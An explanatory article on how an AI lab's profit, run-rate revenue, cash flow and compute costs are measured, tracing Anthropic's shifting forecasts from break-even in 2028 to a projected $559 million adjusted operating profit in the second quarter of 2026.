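# Anthropic's first operating profit and its earlier forecast of profit in 2028

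## How an AI company's profit is measured

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. In May 2026 it told investors that it expected its first operating profit in the second quarter of that year. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* put the expected profit at $559 million. Less than a year earlier, Anthropic had told investors not to expect a profitable year before 2028. How big a change this was depends on what "operating profit" includes and on the difference between a profitable quarter and a profitable year.

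Anthropic sells access to its Claude models. Software developers and large businesses mostly pay for the amount of text the models process, both input and output, measured in fragments of words called tokens. Other customers pay a monthly subscription. Most of its spending goes on compute, the computing capacity used to train models and run them for customers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, divides AI companies' spending into compute for research and development (which includes training new models), other compute (mainly running finished models for customers), staff, and everything else.

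### One quarter at an invented company

Larkfield is an invented AI company with the same kind of business as Anthropic. From January to March, it had revenue of $1,000 million. Revenue is the value of what a company sold in a period, and every measure of profit starts from it.

Larkfield's managers would probably rather talk about run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Each company chooses its own formula. According to one unnamed person cited by Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, whom Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic takes the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage, multiplies them by 13, and adds a month of subscription revenue multiplied by 12. Larkfield's sales grew through the quarter. In the last 28 days, its customers who pay by usage spent $300 million, and subscriptions bring in $100 million a month, so its run-rate is (300 × 13) + (100 ×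 12), or $5,100 million. That is more than Larkfield has ever taken in over a year, and its revenue in the twelve months to March was $2,400 million. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* treats run-rate as a projection. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a commentary from a share-trading firm, points out that some companies annualise bookings, meaning signed orders, instead of revenue. Two companies' run-rates may therefore not be comparable.

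The SEC's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007), from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, compares an income statement to a set of stairs. The reader starts at the top with sales and takes off some costs at each step down. Larkfield's stairs look like this:

| Larkfield, January to March | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,000 |
| Compute for running models for customers | −350 |
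| **Gross profit** | **650** |
| Compute for training and research | −400 |
| Salaries and overheads | −150 |
| Pay in shares | −150 |
| Payments to partners that resell its models | −50 |
| **Operating loss** | **−100** |
| Interest earned on savings | +20 |
| Rise in the value of convertible notes | −500 |
| **Net loss** | **−580** |

Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of producing what the company sold. Gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue, here 65%. Operating profit is revenue minus all the costs of running the business, including computing, research and pay. It excludes interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. Larkfield made an operating loss of $100 million, an operating margin of minus 10%.

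The table follows GAAP, the standard US accounting rules that company filings must follow. Adjusted operating profit is a figure outside those rules: the company takes its operating profit and leaves out some costs by its own definition. Larkfield leaves out pay in shares. That turns a loss of $100 million into a profit of $50 million. (Anthropic's adjusted results also exclude non-cash charitable contributions, according to the research firm Sacra.)

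Net loss is the bottom line under GAAP, and Larkfield's is nearly six times its operating loss because of its convertible notes. A convertible note, according to an SEC glossary (2024), is a loan from an investor to a company that can turn into a different security, typically shares. Larkfield's notes were worth $500 million in January. Investors then decided that the company was worth far more, which raised the value of the shares the notes convert into, and by the end of March the notes were worth $1,000 million. Larkfield books the increase as a loss because it now owes its noteholders something more valuable, although it has paid no cash. As Cape Fear Advisors wrote in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, "The investor's gain is the issuer's charge." A fast-growing company with convertible notes can therefore report an enormous net loss just because its shares have become more valuable.

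Larkfield's cash flow has to be calculated separately from its profit. Its $580 million net loss included $500 million from revaluing the notes and $150 million of pay in shares, neither of which took any cash. It also included $20 million of depreciation, which spreads the price of equipment over the years it is used. Larkfield bought $400 million of chips on the first day of the quarter and expects to use them for five years, so it charges a twentieth of the price to each quarter (the table includes this under training). Customers also paid $60 million in advance for usage that Larkfield will deliver, and book as revenue, later in the year. Adding the three non-cash charges and the advance payments back to the net loss gives $150 million of cash received from operations. Free cash flow is that figure minus cash spent on equipment and buildings, which for Larkfield is 150 − 400, or minus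 $250 million. Negative free cash flow is called cash burn, and a company has to cover it from savings, borrowing or new investors. With $2,000 million in the bank, Larkfield could continue at this rate for two years.

Larkfield could accurately report both a $50 million adjusted operating profit and a $580 million net loss for the same three months.

### Training, shares and the timing of cash

For an AI lab, the biggest accounting choice is how to classify training costs. Gross margin often leaves them out. *Anthropic expects a second straight quarter of adjusted operating profit* (Dina, 2026) notes that the gross margin newspapers reported for Anthropic in September 2026 did not deduct the cost of training models or the revenue Anthropic shares with distribution partners. Larkfield's 65% margin uses the same definition. If Larkfield counts partner payments as a cost of sales, its margin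 falls to 60%. If it counts training as well, the margin falls to 20%. The operating loss is $100 million in all three cases.

Profit before training is useful for judging whether a company charges enough for each answer its models give, but it is a poor guide to whether the company can support itself. There is a reasonable case for setting training apart. A finished model earns money for as long as customers want it, as a factory does, and companies don't charge the whole price of a factory to the quarter in which it is finished. If Larkfield could spread its $400 million of training and research compute over two years, the charge would be $50 million a quarter and (ignoring instalments from earlier models) the operating loss would become a profit of $350 million minus $100 million, or $250 million. But the SEC's guide lists the cost of researching new products among the operating expenses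 of the period, and the comparison with a factory is weak because a better model may displace the product within a year. A lab that stopped training would save the money but then start losing customers.

The compute cost ratio is compute spending per dollar of revenue. It counts both kinds of compute, which avoids the argument. Larkfield spent $750 million on compute and had $1,000 million of revenue, so its ratio is 75 cents. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) explains that Anthropic uses the inverse, revenue per dollar of compute spending, and calls it "compute efficiency". Higher is better on this measure, and Larkfield's figure is 1.33.

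Pay in shares is more contentious. Companies that exclude it argue that it uses no cash and that its size depends on the share price, which may have little to do with how the business did that quarter. But employees accept shares in place of salary. If Larkfield's staff asked for cash instead, the $150 million would count as salaries, which the company's definition does not exclude, and the adjusted profit of $50 million would become a loss of $100 million. Each new share also reduces the percentage of the company that existing shareholders own. Epoch AI counts pay in shares as spending when it compares AI companies, which seems the better choice for an industry where labs compete for a small number of researchers and can offer them very valuable stock.

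The SEC allows adjusted figures but has warned, according to a legal guide from freewritings.law (2025), that they can distort a company's performance and mislead investors. In letters that appear in Deloitte's *3.4 Non-GAAP Financial Measures and Key Metrics*, SEC staff tell companies to discuss the GAAP result first and give it at least equal prominence.

Cash flow and profit also differ in timing, and an AI lab has unusual control over that timing. Larkfield's purchase of chips reduced its cash by $400 million but its operating result by only $20 million. If it had rented the same chips for $30 million a quarter, its operating loss would have been slightly larger, at $110 million, but its free cash flow would have been $120 million instead of minus $250 million. A lab that rents nearly all its compute can therefore report much higher free cash flow than one that builds data centres, even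 with the same customers and models.

Neither measure includes what a company has promised to pay later. If Larkfield signs a contract in March for $6,000 million of capacity, with service and payments beginning in April, its first-quarter accounts include no cost for it. A reader has to look for such purchase commitments outside the profit figures, usually in the notes to the accounts. In guidance reproduced in Deloitte's *4.11 Presentation of Free Cash Flow*, SEC staff tell companies not to imply that free cash flow is money they can spend as they please, since many have debts to service and other unavoidable payments that the measure does not deduct. The staff add that the term has no uniform definition. *Tuesday's 2-Minute Tip*, a glossary for business journalists, says many investors equate free cash flow with EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). Larkfield's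 EBITDA, excluding the revaluation of the notes, is minus $80 million, while its free cash flow is minus $250 million.

### A profitable quarter and a profitable year

A year's operating profit is the sum of four quarters, so a company can have a profitable quarter in a year when it loses money. Say Larkfield follows its $100 million first-quarter operating loss with a profit of $60 million, a loss of $200 million and a profit of $40 million. It could truthfully announce its first operating profit in July and still end the year with an operating loss of $200 million.

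This pattern is more likely at an AI lab than at a supermarket. Customers sign up day by day, but compute tends to arrive in blocks, when a data centre opens or a rental contract starts, and the company begins paying for each block before it has enough customers to fill it. Spending on training is also uneven. Without any accounting trickery, a quarter will look better than the one before or after if it falls between two large training runs, or if demand exceeds the supply of chips and the company cannot spend more on compute.

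It also means that Anthropic's two statements to investors were compatible, because a company can expect its first profitable year in 2028 and still make a profit in one quarter of 2026. Showing that the earlier forecast was too pessimistic would require a total profit over four quarters, measured the same way as in the forecast.

### Forecasts, press reports and filings

The figures quoted about Anthropic vary in reliability. The company's forecasts to private investors are its own opinion about the future. Accountants cannot audit a quarter before it ends, and a company raising money has a motive to sound promising or to set a target it knows it can beat. A forecast is good evidence of what managers expected, or at least of what they wanted investors to expect.

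The public mostly learns of such forecasts through the press, which can introduce errors beyond any in the forecasts themselves. Reporters usually rely on unnamed people who have seen a document or heard a presentation, and either can leave out a qualifier such as "adjusted". Augment, which traces the second-quarter projection to a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, cautions that such figures are unaudited and that companies may define them differently. Epoch AI, working from The Information's reports about Anthropic, calls its own estimates "somewhat speculative" because second-hand reports leave the accounting basis uncertain.

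Securities filings are the best evidence of a company's profit. Before selling shares to the public, a company must file a registration document, the S-1, with the SEC. It contains the company's accounts under GAAP and a reconciliation of any adjusted figures with those accounts. US law makes the company liable to buyers of its shares for material false statements in the document. The figures still vary in reliability. The accounts for past full years have normally been audited, meaning examined by an independent accountant, but those for the latest quarters have not. The SEC does not vouch for any of them. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, had to state that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, and that the information was incomplete and might change. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration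 Statement* (2026), three weeks later, was still "subject to completion".

The filing also came late. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft to the SEC in June 2026, and the rules did not require it to publish its finances until 15 days before it began presenting the offering to investors. Until the end of October, outsiders had only forecasts, company statements and leaks to judge whether it had made money. The first public version gave accounts only up to 30 June, so even after reading all 421 pages, Williams (2026) had to rely on press reports for third-quarter revenue in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*.

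## What Anthropic told investors in 2025 and January 2026

Anthropic drew up at least three sets of financial forecasts in 2025, with one early in the year, one in the summer and one in December. Journalists obtained parts of each. The forecasts covered more than one scenario. A "base case" is the outcome the company thinks is most likely, as Osawa, Mascarenhas and Palazzolo explain in *Anthropic's Claude Drives Strong Revenue Growth While Powering 'Manus' Sensation*, while a best case assumes very strong sales. News reports often gave only one of the two, so Anthropic seemed to have told investors in the same summer that it would stop burning cash in 2027 and that it would not break even until 2028.

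### Early 2025: an end to cash burn in 2027

On 12 February 2025 The Information, a technology news site, citing two people who had seen the figures, reported that Anthropic had burned $5.6 billion of cash in 2024 and expected to cut that by nearly half in 2025. Anthropic projected revenue of up to $3.7 billion in 2025 and up to $34.5 billion in 2027. Its base case was $2.2 billion in 2025 and $12 billion in 2027, according to a summary of the report in Reuters' *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027* (2025).

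Anthropic also told investors that it would burn $3 billion in 2025 and aimed to be cash flow positive by 2027. TelecomTalk's *Anthropic Projects Up to USD 34.5 Billion in Revenue in 2027* reported this under the heading "Profitability Expected by 2027", but a company can be cash flow positive while making an operating loss.

The revenue forecasts soon looked low. Osawa and colleagues reported that Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $1.4 billion within the first few months of 2025. Sacra put 2025 revenue at $4.585 billion, above even the best-case forecast.

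### Summer 2025: a base case and a best case

That summer Anthropic raised its best-case revenue forecasts for the next three years by roughly 13% to 28%. The Information reported the new figures on 4 November 2025, citing one person with knowledge of the company's finances. Anthropic projected as much as $70 billion of revenue and $17 billion of cash flow in 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* gives the revenue forecasts for earlier years as $4.7 billion in 2025, $15.2 billion in 2026 and $38.9 billion in 2027. In this scenario Anthropic would become cash flow positive as soon as 2027, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Banks on Increased AI Demand for 28% Growth Jump*.

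In its headline, PYMNTS mistakenly presented 28% as Anthropic's projected growth over three years. That figure was the largest increase Anthropic had made to its forecasts. The company was projecting that revenue would grow about fifteenfold over the three years.

The best case depended on business customers and on running the models much more cheaply. Anthropic expected more than 80% of its 2028 revenue to come from businesses and developers who connect their own software to its models. In 2024 it had spent $1.94 on running its models for every dollar it received from paying users, a gross margin of minus 94%. It expected that margin to reach 50% in 2025 and 77% in 2028, or 47% and 75% with non-paying users included.

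The Wall Street Journal published *Anthropic Is on Track to Turn a Profit Much Faster Than OpenAI* (2025) on 10 November, six days after The Information's report. It is the best-sourced of the reports because the newspaper had obtained documents that Anthropic shared with investors in the summer. According to the documents, Anthropic expected "to break even for the first time in 2028". OpenAI, its larger rival, forecast an operating loss of about $74 billion for the same year. The Journal said it was reporting Anthropic's base case, not its more optimistic forecasts.

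In the base case, Anthropic would burn almost $3 billion in 2025, roughly 70% of its $4.2 billion in revenue. It would then burn about a third of revenue in 2026 and 9% in 2027. Despite the falling percentage, Anthropic was probably planning to burn more dollars in 2026 than in 2025, because a third of revenue is more than $3 billion once revenue passes $9 billion.

The two November reports are therefore compatible. Anthropic would still burn some cash in 2027 if sales met its expectations, but would generate cash if they reached the higher level it hoped for.

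Reuters (2025) reported on 15 October that Anthropic was aiming for run-rate revenue of $9 billion by the end of 2025. Its run-rate targets for 2026 were $20 billion in the base case and up to $26 billion in the best case. The $26 billion target is roughly consistent with the $15.2 billion of best-case revenue for 2026. If the run-rate rose at a steady percentage from $9 billion in January to $26 billion in December, revenue for the year would be about $16 billion.

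### January 2026: more revenue, later cash

On 27 January 2026 The Information reported that Anthropic had raised its revenue forecasts again, to as much as $18 billion in 2026 and $55 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure was about 20% higher than the forecast from summer 2025. But Anthropic had also delayed by a year, to 2028, when it expected to have positive cash flow. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Dey, 2026, *Anthropic hikes 2026 revenue forecast 20%, The Information reports*).

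These were also best-case figures. Stock News' *Claude and ClawdBot Ignite AI Agent Frenzy!* (2026), a digest of the press coverage, dates them to an internal meeting in December 2025 and reports that Anthropic expected to generate $2.2 billion in cash in 2028. In the summer, the best case for 2028 had been $17 billion.

Anthropic lowered its cash forecast because it had raised its forecast of costs by more than its forecast of sales. In the summer's best case, revenue of $38.9 billion would cover spending in 2027, but in December's best case, spending that year would exceed revenue of $55 billion. Ignoring differences between when Anthropic books revenue and when customers pay, it must have added more than $16 billion to its planned spending for 2027.

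Most of the money was for compute. For 2026, according to Stock News, Anthropic expected to spend $12 billion on training models and about $7 billion on running them for paying users. That is $19 billion of compute on at most $18 billion of revenue, or about $1.06 for every dollar of revenue, before salaries. The Information's *Anthropic expects to pay Amazon, Google, and Microsoft $80B+ total* reports that the company expected to spend at least $80 billion to run its models on the three companies' servers through 2029, and another $100 billion for training.

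Anthropic's expenses were higher than its revenue, and it had raised its forecast of them by more, which is why The Information could describe them as "outstripping revenue". But compute spending was forecast to grow more slowly than sales. Epoch AI estimates from The Information's reporting that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and about $2.7 billion on running models in 2025, against revenue of $4.5 billion, or about $1.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue. In the December forecast, compute spending would nearly triple in 2026 while revenue quadrupled. Anthropic still expected its finances to improve, but more slowly than it had forecast in the summer.

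Anthropic said in December that it expected a gross margin of 40% for 2025, The Information reported, 10 percentage points below its earlier goal. The cost of running its models on Google's and Amazon's servers was 23% higher than it had expected, according to Wallstreetcn's *Is it difficult to make money with AI?* (2026). That overrun roughly accounts for the lower margin. Anthropic had planned to spend 50 cents of each dollar of revenue on running models, and 23% more is 61.5 cents, which leaves a margin of just under 40%.

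But the cost of running models does not look like the main reason for the delay. If Anthropic spent $7 billion on running models in 2026 and had $18 billion in revenue, its gross margin would rise to about 61%. That margin excludes training, which costs more than running the models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained in February 2026 why training can keep a growing lab unprofitable. In his example, which used round numbers that were not Anthropic's own, a lab spends $1 billion to train a model. The next year the model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it earns $2 billion over its life. But the lab also spends $10 billion that year training its successor, so it loses $7 billion even though the model it is selling was a good investment. On this account, the same expected demand can both raise a lab's sales forecasts and delay positive cash flow. A lab that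 expects $55 billion of revenue in 2027 instead of $39 billion has reason to train a bigger model, and it has to pay for the training before the revenue arrives.

The argument holds only if each new model sells as well as the last, which investors had to judge for themselves. According to Stock News, Anthropic was raising more than $10 billion at the time, at a valuation of $350 billion. It therefore had a motive to raise its sales forecast but little reason to forecast that it would burn cash for longer, so the delay is the more believable half of the January news.

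### What the 2028 guidance meant

| Forecast | Reported by | Measure | Target year | Revenue assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | The Information, 12 February 2025 | Positive cash flow | 2027 | For 2027: $12 billion (base case) or up to $34.5 billion (best case) |
| Summer 2025, base case | The Wall Street Journal, 10 November 2025 | Break-even over a full year | 2028 | For 2025: $4.2 billion (no later figure reported) |
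| Summer 2025, best case | The Information, 4 November 2025 | Positive cash flow | As soon as 2027 | For 2027: $38.9 billion; for 2028: up to $70 billion |
| December 2025, best case | The Information, 27 January 2026 | Positive cash flow | 2028 | For 2026: up to $18 billion; for 2027: $55 billion |

The 2028 guidance, in the table's second row, is Anthropic's base case from the summer of 2025, in which it would first break even over a full year in 2028. The January forecast is also for 2028, but it concerns cash and describes a best case. No outlet reported whether the base case had changed by then. If the best case had been delayed by a year, the base case probably had been too.

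The Journal did not say whether Anthropic would break even in 2028 on operating profit or on cash flow. Its headline is about profit, and it compared Anthropic's break-even directly with OpenAI's operating loss for the same year, which suggests operating profit. But apart from revenue, every other yearly figure it gave for Anthropic's finances is cash burn, and a burn that falls from 70% of revenue to a third and then to 9% would reach about zero in 2028. Either reading is possible, though most later coverage has assumed profit.

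Whether the 2028 guidance referred to cash or profit matters because Anthropic was using up less cash than it was losing on paper. In December 2025 it expected a loss for the year of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, according to Epoch AI. But Fortune reported that month, from forecasts given to investors, that Anthropic was on course to spend $2.8 billion more cash than it took in. If the guidance referred to cash, Anthropic probably expected its first full year of operating profit after 2028.

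Journalists have often treated these measures as interchangeable. The Journal reported that OpenAI expected to burn $9 billion of cash in 2025, and two days later Smith (2025), *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*, called that figure a "net loss". The wording of Anthropic's guidance has also changed, with 2028 going from the most likely year for breaking even to the earliest year for an annual profit. The company had "expected" to break even in 2028. By May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is about to become the first profitable AI lab*, it had told investors not to expect annual profits before 2028. PYMNTS's *Anthropic On Track for First Operating Profit as Revenue Surges* described the guidance as no full-year profit "until at least 2028".

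Amodei has treated the date as very uncertain. In an interview published on 13 February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said Anthropic had told investors it would be profitable from 2028. Amodei did not dispute this, but called the date the company's best attempt at a forecast and said, "We could be profitable in 2026 if the revenue grows fast enough."

Amodei's reason was that a lab has to commit to compute before it knows how much its customers will want. In another made-up example, a lab pays $100 billion for a year's compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for training. Leaving aside salaries and other costs, it makes $50 billion. If demand is stronger and customers need $70 billion of the compute, revenue at the same prices is $210 billion and profit is $110 billion, but only $30 billion of compute remains for training. If customers need just $30 billion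 of the compute, revenue is $90 billion and the lab loses $10 billion. The compute bill is the same each time, so profit depends on how demand compares with the lab's guess. Guessing too high is the more dangerous mistake. Amodei said that even a small miscalculation could ruin the company, and Fortune (2026) took this as the explanation for Anthropic's relatively cautious spending plans.

Patel objected that a lab expecting enormously capable AI by 2028 should be putting every spare dollar into training, and so should not be profitable. Amodei answered that training has diminishing returns. He said that raising its share of compute from 50% to 70% would produce only a slightly better model, and that the lab might do better to spend the money on serving customers or hiring engineers. This is reasonable, but Amodei concedes part of Patel's point. Managers decide how much to spend on training,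 so a forecast of profit in 2028 is partly a prediction about customers and partly a plan to keep training below a certain share of the budget. Anthropic could miss the date by choosing to spend more on training, or reach it early because it could not get enough compute to spend its revenue on.

The 2028 guidance is therefore an incomplete record of what Anthropic thought possible. Investors who saw all the summer forecasts knew that the company might generate cash in 2027. The December forecast was more pessimistic about cash, with Anthropic burning money through 2027 even in the best case. It also became outdated the fastest. Its highest projection for 2026 revenue was $18 billion, but Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months, according to Sacra.

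## The projection of May 2026 and why profit came early

In February 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic could be profitable that year if its revenue grew fast enough. By May the company was telling investors that it expected an operating profit in the second quarter. The Wall Street Journal reported on 20 May, a little over halfway through the quarter, that Anthropic projected an operating profit of $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion, a margin of about 5%. Its revenue in the first quarter was $4.8 billion.

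### The terms of the projection

The $559 million is an adjusted operating profit. It deducts the cost of training models but not stock-based compensation, according to PYMNTS. If stock-based compensation for the quarter exceeded 5% of revenue, the projection would be an operating loss under GAAP.

Anthropic also warned investors that it might not stay profitable through the year, because it planned to spend more on compute.

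Other news organisations soon reported the same projection. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the figures came from recent fundraising materials and that revenue could reach "at least" $10.9 billion (Dastin and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic nears first quarterly profit, agrees to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion monthly*). CNBC's *Anthropic set to hit $10.9 billion in revenue during second quarter* (2026) also relied on an unnamed source. Anthropic declined to comment (Ropek, 2026, *Anthropic says it's about to have its first profitable quarter*). These reports all repeat the company's own estimate, so they are weak evidence that the projection was sound.

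Anthropic had an obvious reason to want an impressive number, because it was in the middle of a funding round. On 28 May it announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). But investors would also find out within weeks if it missed the target, and the revenue projection looks cautious. CNBC reported that revenue for 2026 had already reached $10 billion. If that was true as of 20 May, Anthropic had taken in about $5.2 billion in the first 50 days of the quarter and needed another $5.7 billion in the remaining 41. Its run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion earlier in the month, which is about $129 million a day, or $5.3 billion over 41 days. To reach the target, daily sales had to average about 8% more than that for the rest of the quarter. Run-rate revenue had already risen by more than half since early April. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567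 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that revenue for the quarter was $11.6 billion.

Some coverage treated the projected profit as already made. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic Reportedly Reaches Profitability as Claude Wins Over Businesses*, wrote on 22 May that the revenue "has resulted in" a $559 million profit, although more than five weeks of the quarter remained. CNBC pointed out that second-quarter revenue would exceed sales for the whole of 2025, but first-quarter revenue had already done so.

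### Why sales rose

In December 2025, Fortune still described Anthropic as "nowhere near profitable". Over the next five months, Anthropic's run-rate revenue grew more than fivefold. The table combines the company's announcements, some of which Willison (2026) collected, with its published customer counts.

| Date | Run-rate revenue | Business customers |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2025 | – | More than 300,000 in total |
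| End of 2025 | About $9 billion | – |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | More than 500 spending over $1 million a year each |
| 6 April 2026 | More than $30 billion | More than 1,000 spending over $1 million a year each |
| May 2026 | More than $47 billion | – |

Coding tools contributed most. The Decoder reported that companies had adopted them in large numbers since the start of the year and were also using Claude as an agent, which works through a long task by itself. An agent fixing a bug may read dozens of files, write a change, run the tests, read the errors and try again. Each step uses tokens, and most of Anthropic's business customers pay by the token. A customer who switches from asking questions to assigning tasks can therefore spend many times as much without adding users.

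Usage-based sales to businesses brought in about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, or roughly 80%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Some of these customers were paying for Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time, to find security flaws in their software. Consumers were signing up too, and the Claude app reached the top of Apple's app store in February, after a public dispute in which Anthropic refused the US Defense Department unrestricted use of its models. But since most revenue came from business usage, subscriptions can explain only a small part of the surge.

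The number of large customers is less informative than it looks. Anthropic (2026) said on 6 April that the number spending over $1 million a year had doubled in less than two months. A thousand customers at exactly $1 million would bring in $1 billion a year, about 3% of run-rate revenue at the time. They presumably spent far more than the minimum, but the count does not show how much, or whether a handful of them accounted for most of the spending. Constellation Research's *Anthropic inks deal with Google, Broadcom for TPU capacity* (2026) misread the figure as a doubling of Anthropic's whole base of business customers to 1,000, when the company had counted more than 300,000 six months earlier.

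Higher prices probably played a part. Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's new flagship model, cost the same per token as its predecessor, but its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, could produce up to 47% more tokens from the same text. An analysis by OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, found that the real cost of longer prompts had risen by 12% to 27%, according to The Decoder. Even if every customer had paid 27% more for the same work, the amount of work would still have had to rise by nearly 80% to produce the projected revenue growth. The extra revenue would also not be all profit, because processing more tokens takes more computing.

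Anthropic would have sold more if it had had more compute. By early April it had capped how much customers could use Claude Code, its coding assistant. At times it slowed or restricted access for some users, and it admitted to "inevitable strain" on its infrastructure. Three big AI companies were preparing to sell shares, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX (which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI), and Curry judged Anthropic's outages the worst of the three. At a developer conference in May, Amodei called the growth "too hard to handle", and Quartz (2026) reported that he was hoping for more normal numbers.

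### How extra sales became profit

An AI company has to order compute, its main cost, long before it knows how many customers will come. If demand suddenly doubles, that cost need not double with it, as a restaurant's food bill would.

Amodei told Patel that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (2025) announced one such order, for up to a million of Google's AI chips, which was to provide more than a gigawatt of capacity during 2026. Anthropic's next big agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom, in April 2026, was for capacity from 2027. So while its run-rate revenue was still below $9 billion, Anthropic had probably already ordered much of the compute it was using in the spring of 2026.

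Anthropic's compute orders depend on a guess about revenue growth, and the company deliberately guessed low. Its revenue had grown about tenfold in each of the previous three years. Amodei told Patel that if he assumed this growth would continue, he would expect $1 trillion of annual revenue by the end of 2027 and would buy compute to match. Anthropic would then go bankrupt, he said, if revenue came to only $800 billion. He said the company had bought enough compute for strong growth but not for another tenfold rise every year.

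Demand then rose faster than tenfold a year. At a steady tenfold pace, run-rate revenue would have grown from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $23 billion by the end of May 2026, but it was more than twice that.

Once a data centre is running, its cost within a quarter hardly depends on sales. Anthropic pays for a rented chip whether the chip is serving customers, training a new model or sitting idle. Kahn reports that Anthropic owes much of its committed spending however little its models are used. Even its contract with SpaceX, which either side can end, requires 90 days' notice, about a quarter. When sales exceed the plan, Anthropic can serve the extra customers with idle chips or chips taken from research. It is already paying for those chips, so nearly all of the extra revenue is profit.

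Anthropic can increase its compute spending more easily than it can reduce it. In early May, with demand exceeding its capacity, Anthropic took over all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. It could do this quickly because the building already existed and its owner had capacity to sell. Compute costs rose sharply between the first quarter and the second, but less than revenue did.

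Anthropic spent 71 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter and expected to spend 56 cents in the second. In dollars, compute spending would still rise by almost 80%, from about $3.4 billion on revenue of $4.8 billion to about $6.1 billion on revenue of $10.9 billion. Because revenue would rise by $6.1 billion and compute spending by only $2.7 billion, Anthropic would have $3.4 billion more to pay for everything else. The Decoder summarised this as Anthropic having cut its compute costs, which is true only as a share of revenue.

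The December 2025 forecast is further evidence that profit came from unexpected sales rather than lower spending on compute. Anthropic had expected to spend about $19 billion on compute in 2026 and to earn at most $18 billion in revenue. In the May projection, it would spend about $9.5 billion on compute in the first half of the year, half the amount planned for the full year. This may have been somewhat more than Anthropic had intended to spend by June, since it probably planned to increase spending during the year. Revenue for the same six months would be $15.7 billion, close to the highest forecast for the whole year.

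Anthropic's cost advantages helped keep its compute cost ratio low enough for a profit, but they can't be the main reason the profit came sooner than it expected, because it already had them in 2025, when it was forecasting break-even in 2028. It rents cheaper chips from Google and Amazon, which are also its investors, and has fewer free users to support than OpenAI. It has also been more careful about committing to data centres.

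In February, Patel asked Amodei whether Anthropic expected a profit because it was systematically buying too little compute. Amodei said no, and that demand was hard to predict. But his reasoning partly supports Patel. If ordering too much can bankrupt a company while ordering too little only loses it some sales and research, a sensible manager will order less than the most likely level of demand would require. A company that does this every year will see demand exceed what it planned for more often than not, and will have more profitable quarters than if it had planned for the most likely level.

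Being profitable in this way has drawbacks. Amodei said that a lab that guesses too low could be "very profitable but have no compute for research", and its models might then fall behind. Customers who run into usage limits may also try a competitor. Anthropic responded by buying more capacity. By the end of May, in addition to the SpaceX deal, it had signed agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts and with Google and Broadcom for another five. Each deal would add to its costs when the capacity arrived, whether or not demand still exceeded supply.

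### How little it would have taken to lose the profit

If sales instead fall short of the plan, the compute bill still stays almost the same, so nearly all of the shortfall comes out of profit. The table compares Anthropic's projection with two cases in which one number is worse. All the figures except revenue and profit in the first column are approximate because they are calculated from the ratios above.

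| Second quarter of 2026, $ million | As projected | Revenue 5% lower | Compute still 71 cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10,900 | 10,355 | 10,900 |
| Compute | −6,104 | −6,104 | −7,739 |
| Other costs, excluding pay in shares | −4,237 | −4,237 | −4,237 |
| **Adjusted operating profit or loss** | **559** | **14** | **−1,076** |

If revenue fell 5% short of the projected $10.9 billion for the quarter and costs stayed the same, the profit would almost disappear. The projected profit was equal to less than five days of sales, at about $120 million a day.

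Not every cost is fixed. Anthropic shares revenue with the cloud companies that resell its models, so it would owe them less if it sold less. If these partners would have received ten cents of every lost dollar, a 5% revenue shortfall would reduce the profit by $490 million instead of $545 million, still leaving only about $70 million.

The last column shows how much the improvement in the compute cost ratio mattered. If the ratio had stayed at 71 cents, Anthropic would have spent another $1.6 billion on compute and made an adjusted operating loss of about $1.1 billion, even with revenue more than doubling. A ratio of just over 61 cents would have wiped out the profit. Forlini reports that compute actually cost $5.6 billion in the quarter, or about 48 cents per dollar of revenue. Sales were above the projection and compute spending was below it, which suggests that the compute bill depends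 mostly on when new capacity arrives rather than on sales.

The table also shows a weakness in Amodei's account of the industry's economics. In the example he gave Patel, a lab that predicts demand correctly keeps a third of its revenue as profit, but the example counts only compute costs. Anthropic projected other costs of about 39 cents per dollar of revenue, excluding pay in shares. It expected to keep only 5 cents per dollar, even though demand had exceeded expectations by so much that it was limiting customers' usage, which is when a lab should be most profitable in Amodei's model.

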